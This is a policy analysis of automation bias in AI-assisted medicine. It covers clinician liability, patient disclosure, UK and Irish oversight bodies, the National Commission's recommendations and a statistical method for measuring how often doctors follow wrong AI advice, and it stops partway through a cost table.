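When review fails, the reviewer is easy to blame. A "liability sink" is someone who bears legal responsibility for an error they could not realistically have caught.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues give an example of the pressure this creates. A doctor examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

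Suppose the doctor is right about 98 of 100 such lumps. If she overrides the AI every time, she spares 98 people a biopsy and delays two cancer diagnoses, either of which could end her career. If she follows it every time, she orders 98 needless biopsies, and probably nobody will sue her over any of them. Her legal risk is clearly lower if she follows the AI, whether or not two delayed diagnoses are medically worse than 98 needless biopsies. Liability meant to encourage careful review may therefore encourage commission errors.

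In September 2026, Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing legal claims, responded to a UK national commission's report on AI regulation. It agreed with the commission that clinicians should not be held responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage, and argued that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to control or reduce the risk. It was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendations for updating product liability law, which covers harm from defective products. It said clearer rules would protect doctors from blame for software errors and encourage developers to design safer products.

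Medical Protection has an obvious interest in moving liability away from its members, but the principle is reasonable because a manufacturer can retrain a model and a hospital can lengthen appointments, while a doctor can do neither. The principle is harder to reconcile with Medical Protection's own guidance. The organisation's Safer Practice AI Framework, according to Medical Brief, emphasises systems in which a clinician supervises, validates and signs off the output. By signing to certify that the output was properly checked, the clinician also becomes easier to blame.

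Negligence law should already protect doctors from liability for errors they could not have seen, because a court generally asks whether the doctor met the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. Cases are more difficult when the error was visible but easy to miss. Once everyone knows that a patient had cancer, a faint shadow on the scan looks much clearer than it did on the day. The court may also consider what the doctor could have noticed without considering whether the hospital gave her time to look.

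There are also good reasons to keep clinicians responsible. A doctor who can't be blamed for accepting bad advice has less reason to check it. Patients need someone who is accountable for their care, and may find it hard to hold a software company abroad to account. A manufacturer can't prevent a doctor from using a program on patients it wasn't intended for, or from ignoring an obvious contradiction in the notes.

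Evidence on whether more liability would make doctors more careful is limited. In Liu and Wu's experiment, neither full nor equally shared responsibility clearly changed physicians' accuracy, which gives the idea little support.

Several parties can share liability. A doctor could be liable for ignoring evidence she had time to consider, the hospital for a schedule that made checking impossible, and the manufacturer for a fault or a misleading accuracy figure. In many health systems the employer already pays when an employed doctor is negligent, although the doctor may still face a disciplinary hearing. Dividing liability is fairer than placing it all on one party, but it requires evidence of how the decision was made.

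### What patients learn, and what they can do

Patients do not always learn that AI played a part in their care. The EU AI Act requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, and gives those people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Both rules apply to a specific list of uses, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. A system is not on that list merely because it is a medical device, so a woman whose mammogram was sorted by AI would have to rely on national law or the screening programme's own policy.

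A California law from 2024 requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. A clinic can use this exception even if the professional only skimmed the message. A Texas law from 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

A harmed patient can complain to the hospital or the professional regulator, or sue. To win a negligence claim, she generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the harm. For a missed cancer, she must show that a competent radiologist would have found it. More than two thirds of the women in the Swiss review of interval cancers would have had little basis for a claim against the person who read their images, because the images showed no visible sign of cancer.

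She could also sue the manufacturer. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. Under it, an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some technically complex cases. In the UK, the main product liability statute dates from 1987, and it is unclear how far it covers software supplied on its own.

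Even under the new directive, one wrong answer does not prove that a product is defective. Suppose a manufacturer truthfully states that its program misses 10% of cancers, and the program misses a patient's cancer. It has performed as described. If most competent radiologists would also have trusted the program in her case, the doctor was not negligent either. The patient may then have been harmed by a wrong recommendation and have no claim that would succeed against anyone.

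Disclosure would help the patient ask about the software, request another opinion or begin a complaint, but she still would not know whether the doctor had checked the advice. The statement "A radiologist reviewed your images with the help of AI" would be true whether the radiologist compared the images with earlier scans or only glanced at a low score. The notice may also make her trust sound advice less, as happened in the study of digital medical advice.

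The patient would learn more from a record of what the doctor thought before and after seeing the AI's output. If it showed that the doctor had suspected cancer and changed her mind after seeing a low score, the patient could question that specific decision. There is no such record if the doctor saw the score first, as in the Swedish screening trial.

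## What an external oversight body is and which ones have been proposed

An external oversight body is an organisation, independent of hospitals and manufacturers, that monitors, investigates or restricts the use of AI in care. Independence matters because hospitals have little reason to collect evidence that their own doctors follow bad AI advice, and manufacturers have little reason to publish it.

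Many organisations meet only part of this definition. A press release from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), quotes the head of Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in live use in the National Health Service (NHS). Such a company is separate from the AI's manufacturer, but if the hospital is its customer, the hospital can decide what the company examines and end the contract. A government committee may have no such ties but also no right to see patients' records.

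### Four tests of an external body

The usefulness of an oversight body's independence depends on who appoints and funds it, what data it can demand, what actions it can order, and whom it reports to.

A body can more easily publish an unwelcome finding if the people it criticises don't choose its leaders or control its income. Fees are less of a problem when those who pay them can't choose a different body. In Great Britain, organisations called Approved Bodies assess medium- and high-risk medical devices, as the MHRA explains. A manufacturer chooses and pays its Approved Body, so a strict one could lose customers. English hospitals also pay fees to their inspectorate, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), but they can't switch to a more lenient one.

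Whether an oversight body can detect automation bias depends on the data it can access. In the earlier example, the AI was right about 900 of 1,000 patients. A body that received only the AI's answers and the eventual diagnoses could calculate this accuracy but would learn nothing about the doctors. If it also received the doctors' final decisions, it could see that they matched the AI's wrong answer for 65 of the other 100 patients. It would also need the doctors' first judgements to see that in 35 of those 65 cases, the doctor had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

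Ordinary hospital records don't include what the clinician concluded before seeing the AI's advice, so an oversight body would need more than the right to see existing records. It would also need the power to make hospitals record that first judgement, at least for a sample of cases.

Withdrawing a product, the most familiar order a safety body can give, is a poor remedy for automation bias. In the same example, withdrawing the software would prevent the 35 lost decisions but leave doctors with 90 fewer right decisions overall. It would usually be better to order the hospital to give doctors more time per case, or to have specialists re-examine a sample of decisions. A body with authority only over products couldn't make a hospital change its schedule, though it could make a manufacturer redesign the screen.

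The last test is who receives the findings. If a report goes only to the hospital, the hospital may not share it. A health minister can act on a national problem, but may also be urging hospitals to adopt AI and may not welcome evidence that doctors follow its mistaken advice. A body that has to publish its findings depends less on the recipient's goodwill.

### Who can observe doctors and who sees only the product

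Product regulators, such as the MHRA in the UK and the FDA in the United States, decide which devices can go on sale and monitor their safety afterwards. Most of their information comes from manufacturers and from problems reported by clinicians and patients. They learn how doctors respond to a product only if the manufacturer has tested this or someone recognises an incident and reports it.

ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, described this weakness in its evidence to the MHRA, arguing that enforcement is designed for tangible failures, whereas information systems do harm indirectly, for instance through misleading outputs and over-trust. An infusion pump that delivers ten times the intended dose leaves evidence of a fault, but if a radiologist clears a woman with cancer after seeing a low AI score, the error looks like an ordinary missed cancer. ABHI concluded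 that regulators need performance monitoring and analysis of real-world data. This is a notable position for an industry body, since its members would probably have to supply some of the data.

A regulator could learn more by requiring manufacturers to test, before sale, whether doctors catch errors planted in the software's output. This would give it evidence about doctors as well as software, but the doctors would know they were being tested.

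A care inspectorate, such as the CQC in England or HIQA in Ireland, examines hospitals. Inspectors can visit a department, interview staff and ask for records. They could discover that a radiologist has a minute for each case, or that nobody has looked at the log of accepted and rejected AI advice. Automation bias is likely in these conditions, which a product regulator would rarely see. But inspectors also cover staffing, infection control and much else, and few of them could tell whether a particular scan showed a visible tumour.

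Safety investigators study what went wrong in selected cases, without deciding who was to blame. England has the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which can require organisations to supply evidence but can only recommend changes. Its staff can watch clinicians work and ask why a mistake seemed reasonable at the time, which makes this kind of body well suited to explaining automation bias. But a handful of cases can't show how common the bias is, and clinicians may be wrong about their own reasoning, like those in the crossover trial who denied that the AI had misled them.

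In 2025 the UK government announced plans to move the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which can penalise hospitals. This may make doctors less willing to admit to an investigator that they barely looked at a scan.

An investigator can examine software that a product regulator does not cover. For example, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) announced HSSIB's current investigation of ambient voice technology in hospitals. This software listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the MHRA has confirmed that some of these products are not medical devices, because their only purpose is to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review.

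That exemption relies on the clinician to catch any error in the draft. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) reports that one supplier's technology will soon reach 1,239 general practices and more than 70,000 hospital and community clinicians in the English Midlands.

An independent testing laboratory tests only the software, by running it on stored cases with known diagnoses. This is a good way to compare products or find groups of patients for whom one performs badly. Hospitals could use the results to decide where to withhold the AI's advice. But the laboratory would learn nothing about automation bias unless it also recruited doctors and tested them with the software.

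A shared registry collects records from many hospitals, so it can reveal patterns that no single hospital would notice, but only in the data that hospitals enter. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry, for example, compares AI results with radiologists' reports, but high agreement between them is as ambiguous as it is in a single hospital's log. A registry that also held first judgements and later diagnoses could resolve the ambiguity, and could be used to compare hospitals that use the same product. It would have no power to make a hospital with poor results improve.

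Some respondents to a UK consultation on medical AI feared that safety monitoring would give manufacturers inappropriate access to patients' data. To address this concern, a public body could hold the registry and send manufacturers only the results.

An advisory committee usually has no data of its own and no power to give orders. Its influence depends on whether a government adopts its advice.

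These bodies could complement one another. A registry might show that doctors at one hospital abandon correct answers unusually often, an investigator could find out why, and an inspectorate could press the hospital to fix the cause. If the same pattern appeared wherever hospitals used a particular product, the regulator could raise it with the manufacturer.

### The UK Commission and its call for evidence

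In September 2025 the MHRA set up an advisory committee, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, to recommend a new regulatory framework. Alastair Denniston, a hospital eye doctor and professor of regulatory science, chaired it, with Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, as deputy chair.

The Commission was not external to the MHRA, the regulator whose powers it was reviewing, although the government describes it as independent and its chairs had standing of their own. The chairs led it "on behalf of the MHRA", according to the MHRA's summary of the Commission's call for evidence (2026). The agency also provided the secretariat, and its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, chaired one of the four working groups. These ties don't make the Commission's advice wrong, but they perhaps made it less likely to recommend a rival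 to the MHRA.

The call for evidence ran for about six weeks, from December 2025 to 2 February 2026, and drew 761 responses. Individuals sent 511 and organisations sent 238, while the remaining respondents didn't say which they were. In each of the main groups, 61% to 68% said that current post-market surveillance, meaning the collection of safety data on products in use, was insufficient. Most industry respondents also took this view. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages don't represent doctors or the public in general.

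Respondents raised automation bias mainly as a reason for more training. Healthcare professionals said that a lack of AI-specific training increases the risk, and one charity blamed poor digital literacy. Professionals and their organisations also warned that doctors might rely on AI at the expense of their own judgement. Patients wanted a human clinician to check decisions that involve AI, and industry respondents supported keeping a human in the loop.

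Both remedies are weaker than these responses imply, because wrong advice still misled the trained doctors in the Pakistani ChatGPT trial. Nevertheless, in workshops that the Health Foundation, a charity, ran for the Commission with 78 members of the public, participants considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI. A hospital could formally meet this condition with a reviewer who approves everything.

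One of the eight policy questions in the call for evidence described automation bias without naming it. The question was who should be liable after an adverse outcome, with a suggestion that respondents consider a professional who follows an AI's wrong answer and one who overrides its right answer. None of the eight questions was about how to find out how often these errors happen.

Denniston and Hughes wrote in their foreword that governance, oversight or training might deal with some of the issues better than national regulation, but they did not specify which. Automation bias is plausibly one of them, since it depends so much on how each hospital uses the software.

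Several respondents proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents, and one professional wanted it to cover misdiagnoses and incorrect treatment recommendations. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, through which people report side effects of medicines, also accepts reports about AI-enabled devices, but some healthcare professionals didn't know this. Others said heavy workloads lead staff to report too few incidents of any kind.

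Reports of harm help regulators find dangerous products, but they can't be used to measure automation bias. Suppose clinicians report 20 cases in a year in which they followed wrong advice. They followed 80% of the software's errors if it was wrong 25 times, but only 1% if it was wrong 2,000 times. A regulator therefore also needs to know about the errors that clinicians caught. One public body suggested analysing near misses and false negatives as well as errors, which would give a better measure, but doctors still won't report wrong advice if they never realise it was wrong.

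### The 44 recommendations

The Commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), its central conclusion was that regulation must become "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide". This means stricter rules for riskier products, checks that continue after sale, and duties for hospitals and professionals as well as manufacturers.

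The recommendation most relevant to automation bias concerns human factors, the study of how people use equipment and why they make mistakes with it. The Commission wants the MHRA to give manufacturers guidance on human factors in the development, design and testing of AI devices, a recommendation HSSIB strongly welcomed. In good guidance, the MHRA could ask manufacturers to measure how often users follow the product's errors and whether a different screen reduces this. Reporting only overall accuracy would not be enough. But manufacturers would still run the tests, and they can usually use methods other than those in the guidance.

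The Commission also proposes staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the manufacturer would receive fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. Only hospitals that could show they were ready for AI would take part. The supervised stage would be a good time to record doctors' first judgements, because everyone involved would already expect extra work.

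However, the results would probably look better than those from later practice. Doctors who know a product is on probation may check it more carefully, and they will not yet have seen months of correct answers. A model could pass this stage and still cause more automation bias two years later, in a hospital with fewer specialists.

Continuous monitoring should in principle deal with changes like these. The Commission wants AI devices to be monitored in real-world use for as long as hospitals use them, with more regular performance reports and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance. How well this works depends heavily on what counts as performance. Suppose a program stays 90% accurate for three years while the doctors who use it gradually stop checking its output. More of its errors will reach patients, but monitoring that tracks only the software will show no change.

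A related recommendation would let the MHRA identify AI devices in use and trace which version each hospital has. An update can change a product's advice, as in the chest-pain case. If doctors at twenty hospitals began to miss more cancers in the same month, a record of versions could show whether the hospitals had all just received an update.

Other recommendations are for hospitals. HTN describes a "readiness toolbox" that would help hospitals assess whether they have the right controls and governance before using a product. Hospitals would also share their methods and learn from a collection of other hospitals' practices. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals would set out which risk controls each side must provide, so that frontline staff don't carry all the responsibility once a product is in use.

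These measures could reduce automation bias if they led hospitals to audit a sample of decisions or allow more time for review. But a hospital that assesses its own readiness is not under external oversight. It could report that all its radiologists had completed a course without checking whether they still caught the software's errors.

The Commission also recommends stronger enforcement, including fines for manufacturers that break the law. Fines might make manufacturers report problems sooner, but they would not apply to a hospital that gave doctors too little time to check an AI's advice. Another proposal would let the public look up safety information about particular devices, including adverse incidents. A patient could learn that a product had caused problems elsewhere, but not whether her own doctor had relied on it too heavily.

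The Commission is also concerned about AI software that receives very little outside scrutiny. Many manufacturers declare their own software to be Class I, the lowest-risk category, and the Commission thinks some of it may need further oversight before use. If a product were moved into a higher class, an Approved Body would assess it and could at least ask the manufacturer for evidence about users.

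### More powers for the existing regulator

The Commission chose to strengthen the MHRA. The official summaries and HTN's longer account list the MHRA, the health department and existing healthcare organisations as responsible for the work, and don't mention a new oversight body.

There are sensible reasons for this choice. The National AI Commission's minutes list existing sources of assurance: device regulation, clinical safety standards, professional regulation and evaluation by NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Respondents to the call for evidence complained of duplication and fragmented oversight, and another organisation could worsen both. A new body would also need years to recruit staff and gain legal powers, some of which the MHRA already has.

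The MHRA fits the definition of an external oversight body because it belongs to neither the manufacturer nor the hospital. It is less independent in who pays it and who receives its reports. It is an agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, which is responsible for the NHS in England. The department provides most of the money for regulating devices, and fees cover the rest, according to the UK Government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*.

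The same government wants the NHS to become "the most AI-enabled healthcare system in the world". Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, has said he wants the UK to be the best place to get AI products to patients "safely, quickly" and with public trust. These aims are compatible if the products work well and doctors use them carefully, but they would conflict if the MHRA found that doctors needed twice as long to review AI advice, because much of the promised time saving would disappear.

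On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Tallon welcomed the "oversight structure" for delivering them. The phrase refers to managing the reforms, not to a new body to monitor AI in hospitals.

Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the promised timetable:

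- By December 2026, the MHRA will publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices after they go into use.
- In 2027, it will begin consulting on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them.
- By spring 2027, the government will publish a full plan with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations.

The government has also promised to explore staged authorisation. Acceptance is a political commitment and did not itself change the law, so manufacturers and hospitals have the same legal duties until new rules take effect.

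None of these early steps is specifically about automation bias. The most promising opportunity is the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA, developers and healthcare organisations try out methods of regulation before applying them widely. The MHRA opened applications in October. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), this phase will focus on post-market surveillance and safe management throughout a device's life. A project could test whether hospitals can record first judgements without slowing care too much, but it could equally well track only the software's accuracy.

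Like the *Lancet* viewpoint, *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), an article from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, warns that a human in the loop can become a superficial safeguard. It argues that institutions should ask whether particular people are using a system safely in a particular place, as well as whether the model is safe.

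Hospitals would have to answer much of that question themselves, because the MHRA can ask for better data but depends on hospitals to produce it. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

### Ireland and proposals elsewhere

HIQA, a care inspectorate in Ireland, wrote the country's national guidance on AI. It published a draft in January 2026, consulted on it, and issued the final version in July. The guidance advises health and social care services but does not create new legal duties.

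HIQA is a statutory body, separate from hospitals and manufacturers, and answers to the health minister. It can inspect public hospitals, examine their records and publish what it finds. It can cancel a nursing home's registration, but it has no similar power to close a public hospital. Its influence over hospitals therefore depends mostly on publicity and on pressure from the minister.

An inspectorate can look at uses of AI that device law may not cover, such as the AI-written discharge summaries and referral letters in HIQA's draft. An inspector could ask how a hospital makes sure clinicians read these documents, and whether anyone compares a sample with the patient's notes. The inspector would then be monitoring over-reliance from outside the hospital. Guidance on good practice provides such monitoring only if inspectors check whether hospitals follow it.

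The Maxim Institute, a New Zealand think tank, has proposed stronger measures: audits, a register of AI tools and a power to withdraw them. The audits could detect automation bias if auditors examined doctors' decisions as well as the software's results. Auditors could use the register to decide where to look, but it would contain no evidence of how doctors use the tools, as a registry of cases would. The power to withdraw a tool would be most useful when doctors could not reasonably catch its errors.

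The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society, has proposed policies on human review within hospitals, but someone would still have to check whether the reviewers notice errors. AMIA's policies can influence employers and lawmakers but have no legal force. The same is true of a policy brief from Global Health Hub Germany, a network of organisations and individuals working on global health. South Africa's AI framework comes from a government but is still a draft.

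The table compares the British and Irish bodies. Only the MHRA's current powers, HSSIB's powers and HIQA's powers of inspection are already law.

| Body | Status | Independence | Data access | Powers | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA now | Rules in force | Agency of the health department, which mostly funds its device work | Manufacturers' evidence and incident reports | Can restrict or withdraw devices | General duties on manufacturers to design safe products |
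| MHRA after reform | Recommendations accepted, details to follow | No change announced | Continuous monitoring, version tracing, more regular performance reports | Stronger enforcement, including fines for manufacturers | Guidance on human factors |
| National Commission | Advisory; published its recommendations | Set up by the MHRA, which ran its secretariat | Evidence that people volunteered | None | Respondents raised it, mainly as a training problem |
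| HSSIB | In operation, with a planned move into the CQC | Public body funded by the health department | Can require evidence for an investigation | Recommendations only | Investigating ambient voice technology |
| HIQA | Inspection powers in force; AI guidance final but advisory | Statutory body that answers to the health minister | Inspections and hospital records | Publishes findings but can't close a public hospital | Draft guidance covered AI-written documents that clinicians approve |

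The bodies that can examine a hospital's records would still find few cases where doctors recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. The planned UK reforms would give the MHRA much more information about products, but no announced measure would require hospitals to record these first judgements.

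## The argument for an external body, tested premise by premise

Without a record of what doctors thought before they saw the AI's advice, nobody outside a hospital can tell how often that advice led them into error. The argument for giving an external body the job of finding out has five premises:

1. Over-reliance on AI harms patients in practice.
2. Remedies inside the clinic leave much of this harm in place.
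3. Hospitals and manufacturers lack the data or the incentive to find it.
4. An outside body could find it and bring about a change.
5. The benefit would exceed the cost.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five being true would be only about 33%. They aren't fully independent, since proof of serious harm would also increase the likely benefit, but one weak premise is enough to defeat the argument.

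### Harm in practice

In experiments, wrong advice from computers has led clinicians to miss cancers, overlook dangerous prescriptions and give up correct diagnoses. Evidence from real care is more limited. In the clearest example, which predates modern AI, clinicians accepted computers' misreadings of heart tracings.

Sceptics can point to good overall results. The Swedish MASAI trial found no increase in interval cancers with AI. *The Risk of Standing Still* (Agarwal, Assamoi and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, cites a San Diego sepsis-monitoring program that reduced deaths in hospital by 17%. If patients do better with AI than without it, a regulator might reasonably spend its time on something else.

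Even if the AI's advice improves decisions on average, some of the remaining errors may be avoidable. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the advice corrected 125 wrong decisions and made 35 correct ones wrong. Oversight would be useful if it prevented some of those 35 errors without losing many of the 125 corrections.

Nobody knows how many real patients are in the position of those 35. The Health Foundation reviewed research on AI harms for the UK Commission in early 2026 and found little evidence from real-world use. Over-reliance almost certainly harms some patients, but in a country the size of Britain the number could be dozens or thousands a year.

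### What clinics can fix themselves

Remedies tested so far have had mixed results. Wrong AI advice still misled doctors who had training or explanations, and asking doctors to make their own judgment before seeing the advice helped in only some studies.

The traffic-light trial was more encouraging, and designers have only recently begun to test such ideas on LLMs. A hospital that adopted the best screen design, gave doctors enough time and hid the AI's output from second readers might remove most of the problem before an external body could start work.

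But the hospital wouldn't know whether it had succeeded. Most of these experiments lasted a single session, and a warning light that has been green for months may get as little attention as any other routine signal. A trial that followed one remedy through a year of ordinary care would be much better evidence. If it showed that a cheap change prevented most of the harmful errors, regulators should require the change, and the case for a body to keep measuring the problem would be much weaker.

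### Why hospitals and manufacturers may not look

Manufacturers know what their software recommended but rarely know what the doctor then did. Hospitals can know both, but they have reasons not to look, since evidence that their radiologists followed wrong advice is also evidence for a negligence claim. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, described this pressure in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said that after a fatal mistake, hospital lawyers advise saying nothing to the family because the case might go to court, even though the law requires hospitals to be candid. Hunt campaigns on patient safety and gave no figures, but the conflict he described is plausible.

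However, hospitals do investigate themselves. Penny Dash, the chair of NHS England, told the same hearing that local teams lead around 3,000 safety investigations a year, and argued that investigations should start at the front line, where the clinical expertise is. A manufacturer would also gain an advantage over its competitors if it could prove that doctors use its product well.

Dash compared the faults that local teams should catch to a missing bolt. People can see that a bolt is missing, but a cancer missed after a low AI score looks like any other missed cancer, so nobody investigates the AI. Even a hospital with no wish to hide anything sees too few AI errors in a year to detect a pattern. The claim about incentives is weaker than the claim about data. A law could require hospitals to measure and publish how often doctors follow wrong AI advice, though someone outside the hospital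 would still have to check the figures.

### A procedure for finding it

An outside body could measure automation bias as follows:

1. Choose one use of AI, such as reading chest X-rays, and log every output at the participating hospitals, along with the software version.
2. Have doctors record a judgement before they see the output, and then their final decision.
3. Establish the true diagnosis later from biopsies, further scans and disease registries. Ask specialists who haven't seen the AI's output to review disputed cases and a random sample of the rest.
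4. Count how often the AI was wrong and how often doctors followed it when it was. Count rejections of correct advice too.
5. Compare hospitals, allowing for differences in their patients.
6. Send investigators to hospitals with unusually high rates, and order a change, such as more time per case.
7. Measure again.

The second step would alter some products. In the Swedish screening trial, for instance, it would have meant hiding the risk score at first.

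### How many errors it takes

Suppose doctors follow wrong advice 30% of the time in one hospital and 50% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when no difference exists, the number of wrong recommendations needed from each hospital is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.4 is the average of the two rates.

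A hospital with 2,000 AI-assisted cases a year and an AI error rate of 1% has 20 wrong recommendations a year. If its doctors followed eight of them, the estimated rate of following wrong advice would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points would require about 93 wrong recommendations. Collecting that many would take nearly five years, and by then the software would probably have changed several times.

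Pooling cases from many hospitals makes the task manageable:

| Comparison | Wrong recommendations needed | Time at 20 per hospital per year |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital with another | 93 from each | Nearly 5 years |
| One hospital (50%) with a precisely known national rate (30%) | 44 | Just over 2 years |
| Ten hospitals with ten others | About 181 from each group | About 11 months |

The number of errors required is higher in the last row because doctors in the same hospital tend to behave alike, so 20 cases from one hospital provide less information than 20 from different hospitals. The figure assumes a modest similarity (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), which multiplies the number required by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95.

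Distinguishing 30% from 40% is harder and takes about 356 wrong recommendations per group, even without that adjustment. If the body counts only cases in which the doctor's first judgement was right, and doctors are initially right in 70% of the cases where the AI is wrong, it needs 133 wrong recommendations to get 93 usable ones. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%, a single hospital would need 23 years to collect 93, although the AI would also be making far fewer errors.

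A high rate should lead to an investigation before any penalty. If the body compared each of 100 identical hospitals with the national rate at the 5% level, about five would look unusual by chance, two or three of them unusually bad.

### When nobody learns the truth

The calculation assumes that the body knows when the AI was wrong. It often won't, and the missing cases distort the result because the doctor's response to the advice affects whether anyone checks it.

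Suppose an AI wrongly clears 100 patients who have a disease. Doctors overrule it for 50 of them and order tests, which confirm the disease. They accept the all-clear for the other 50, of whom only 20 are diagnosed by the time the external body counts the errors. The body then knows of 70 wrong all-clears, of which doctors accepted 20, so it calculates that doctors accept 29% of wrong all-clears when the true rate is 50%.

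False alarms create the opposite distortion. If doctors act on 50 of 100 false alarms, tests show that those 50 patients are healthy. They dismiss the other 50, and later records confirm that 20 of those patients are healthy, while the other 30 never have another test. The body would calculate that doctors followed 50 of 70 false alarms, or 71%, when they followed half.

A hospital that follows its patients carefully will find more of the diseases it missed, so it may wrongly appear to rely on AI more heavily than a hospital that loses track of its patients.

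Waiting for the next screening round would recover some missing diagnoses but delay the result by about two years. Specialist review of a random sample is quicker and can include cases where the doctor and the AI agreed. But for some conditions, specialists will disagree about what the evidence showed. If they review 97 of a hospital's 1,940 cases with no later sign of an error, each error they find stands for 20 in the full set, so one disputed reading could double the hospital's estimated number of AI errors.

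The body should therefore publish a range that reflects the unknown cases, and compare hospitals only if their follow-up is similar. The procedure would work best for conditions that a later test can reliably confirm or rule out, such as many cancers and fractures. It would work poorly for sepsis, where early treatment can make a correct alert look false.

### The record of incident reports and investigations

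Incident reporting would be a cheaper way to find automation bias, but its record is poor. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* lists under-reporting and inconsistent reporting between settings among the problems raised in the UK call for evidence.

Under-reporting can make the hospital with the larger problem look safer. Suppose doctors at one hospital follow ten wrong AI recommendations and report eight, while doctors at another follow 40 and report four. The second hospital reports half as many cases as the first, although it had four times as many. A regulator that punished hospitals for high reported numbers would punish the first hospital, even though it had fewer cases and reported most of them.

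Companies working on healthcare AI discussed the MHRA's Yellow Card reporting scheme at a roundtable in February 2026 with techUK, their trade association. They considered it poorly suited to AI and thought reports from clinicians would not be enough. Among other things, they suggested building reporting into patient-record software and monitoring patterns in clinicians' reliance on AI, which is close to the procedure described above. Only eight organisations took part, but the idea evidently has some support in the industry.

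Accident investigators have had more success in industries where accidents are easy to notice. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch published 198 final reports in 2025 (AAIB, *Annual Safety Review 2025*). It made nine formal recommendations, and the industry voluntarily took 97 significant safety actions as a direct result of the investigations. In the same year, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch received 488 notifications, carried out preliminary examinations of 54 and fully investigated 16 (RAIB, 2026). Examining many events briefly and a few closely would suit medical AI too, but someone first has to notice an event and report it.

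HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, follows the same model on a small scale. Rosie Benneyworth, its interim chief executive, told the Health and Social Care Committee that it has about 50 staff and made 37 recommendations, all to national organisations, between its launch in October 2023 and March 2026. She said one of the recommendations, about tears in the body's main artery, was saving 300 lives a year.

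Hunt, who set up HSSIB's predecessor, thinks the main failure comes after an investigation. He told the committee that airlines replace a faulty part worldwide when investigators tell them to, but that hospitals are busy and often do little. He cited the Dash review's count of 1,400 recommendations from public inquiries over 30 years. A body that could recommend longer appointments but not require them might find automation bias without reducing it.

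Staff might also be less open with a body that could give orders and penalise their hospital. They speak openly to HSSIB because the law restricts what it can disclose, an arrangement known as "safe space".

The government ran into this problem when it planned to move HSSIB into the CQC, the care inspectorate. In May, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) promised in its fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026) to keep the confidentiality rules after the merger. The CQC still warned that it could end up arguing against itself in the High Court, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*. Ministers dropped the plan in October 2026, as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports, and DHSC now says that the bill will preserve HSSIB's current status.

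An external body could avoid the conflict by showing whoever orders changes how often doctors at a hospital followed wrong advice, while investigators keep what individual doctors told them confidential.

### What it would cost and what it might prevent

The government's *Health Services Safety Investigations Body Impact Assessment* put the cost of an independent HSSIB at £51.6 million over ten years and the net benefit at minus £51.6 million, so it assigned no monetary value to the harm that investigations might prevent. This is common when benefits are hard to predict, but it means nobody had shown in advance that even an existing investigator's benefit would exceed its cost.

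A monitoring body with a similar budget would cost about £5 million a year. Suppose it covered 100 hospitals with 2,000 AI-assisted cases each. Suppose also that the AI's advice led doctors to abandon a correct judgement in 20% of the cases where it was wrong, and that oversight prevented a quarter of these reversals.

| AI error rate | Wrong recommendations a year | Right judgements lost | Losses prevented | Cost per loss prevented |
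|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | £10,000 |
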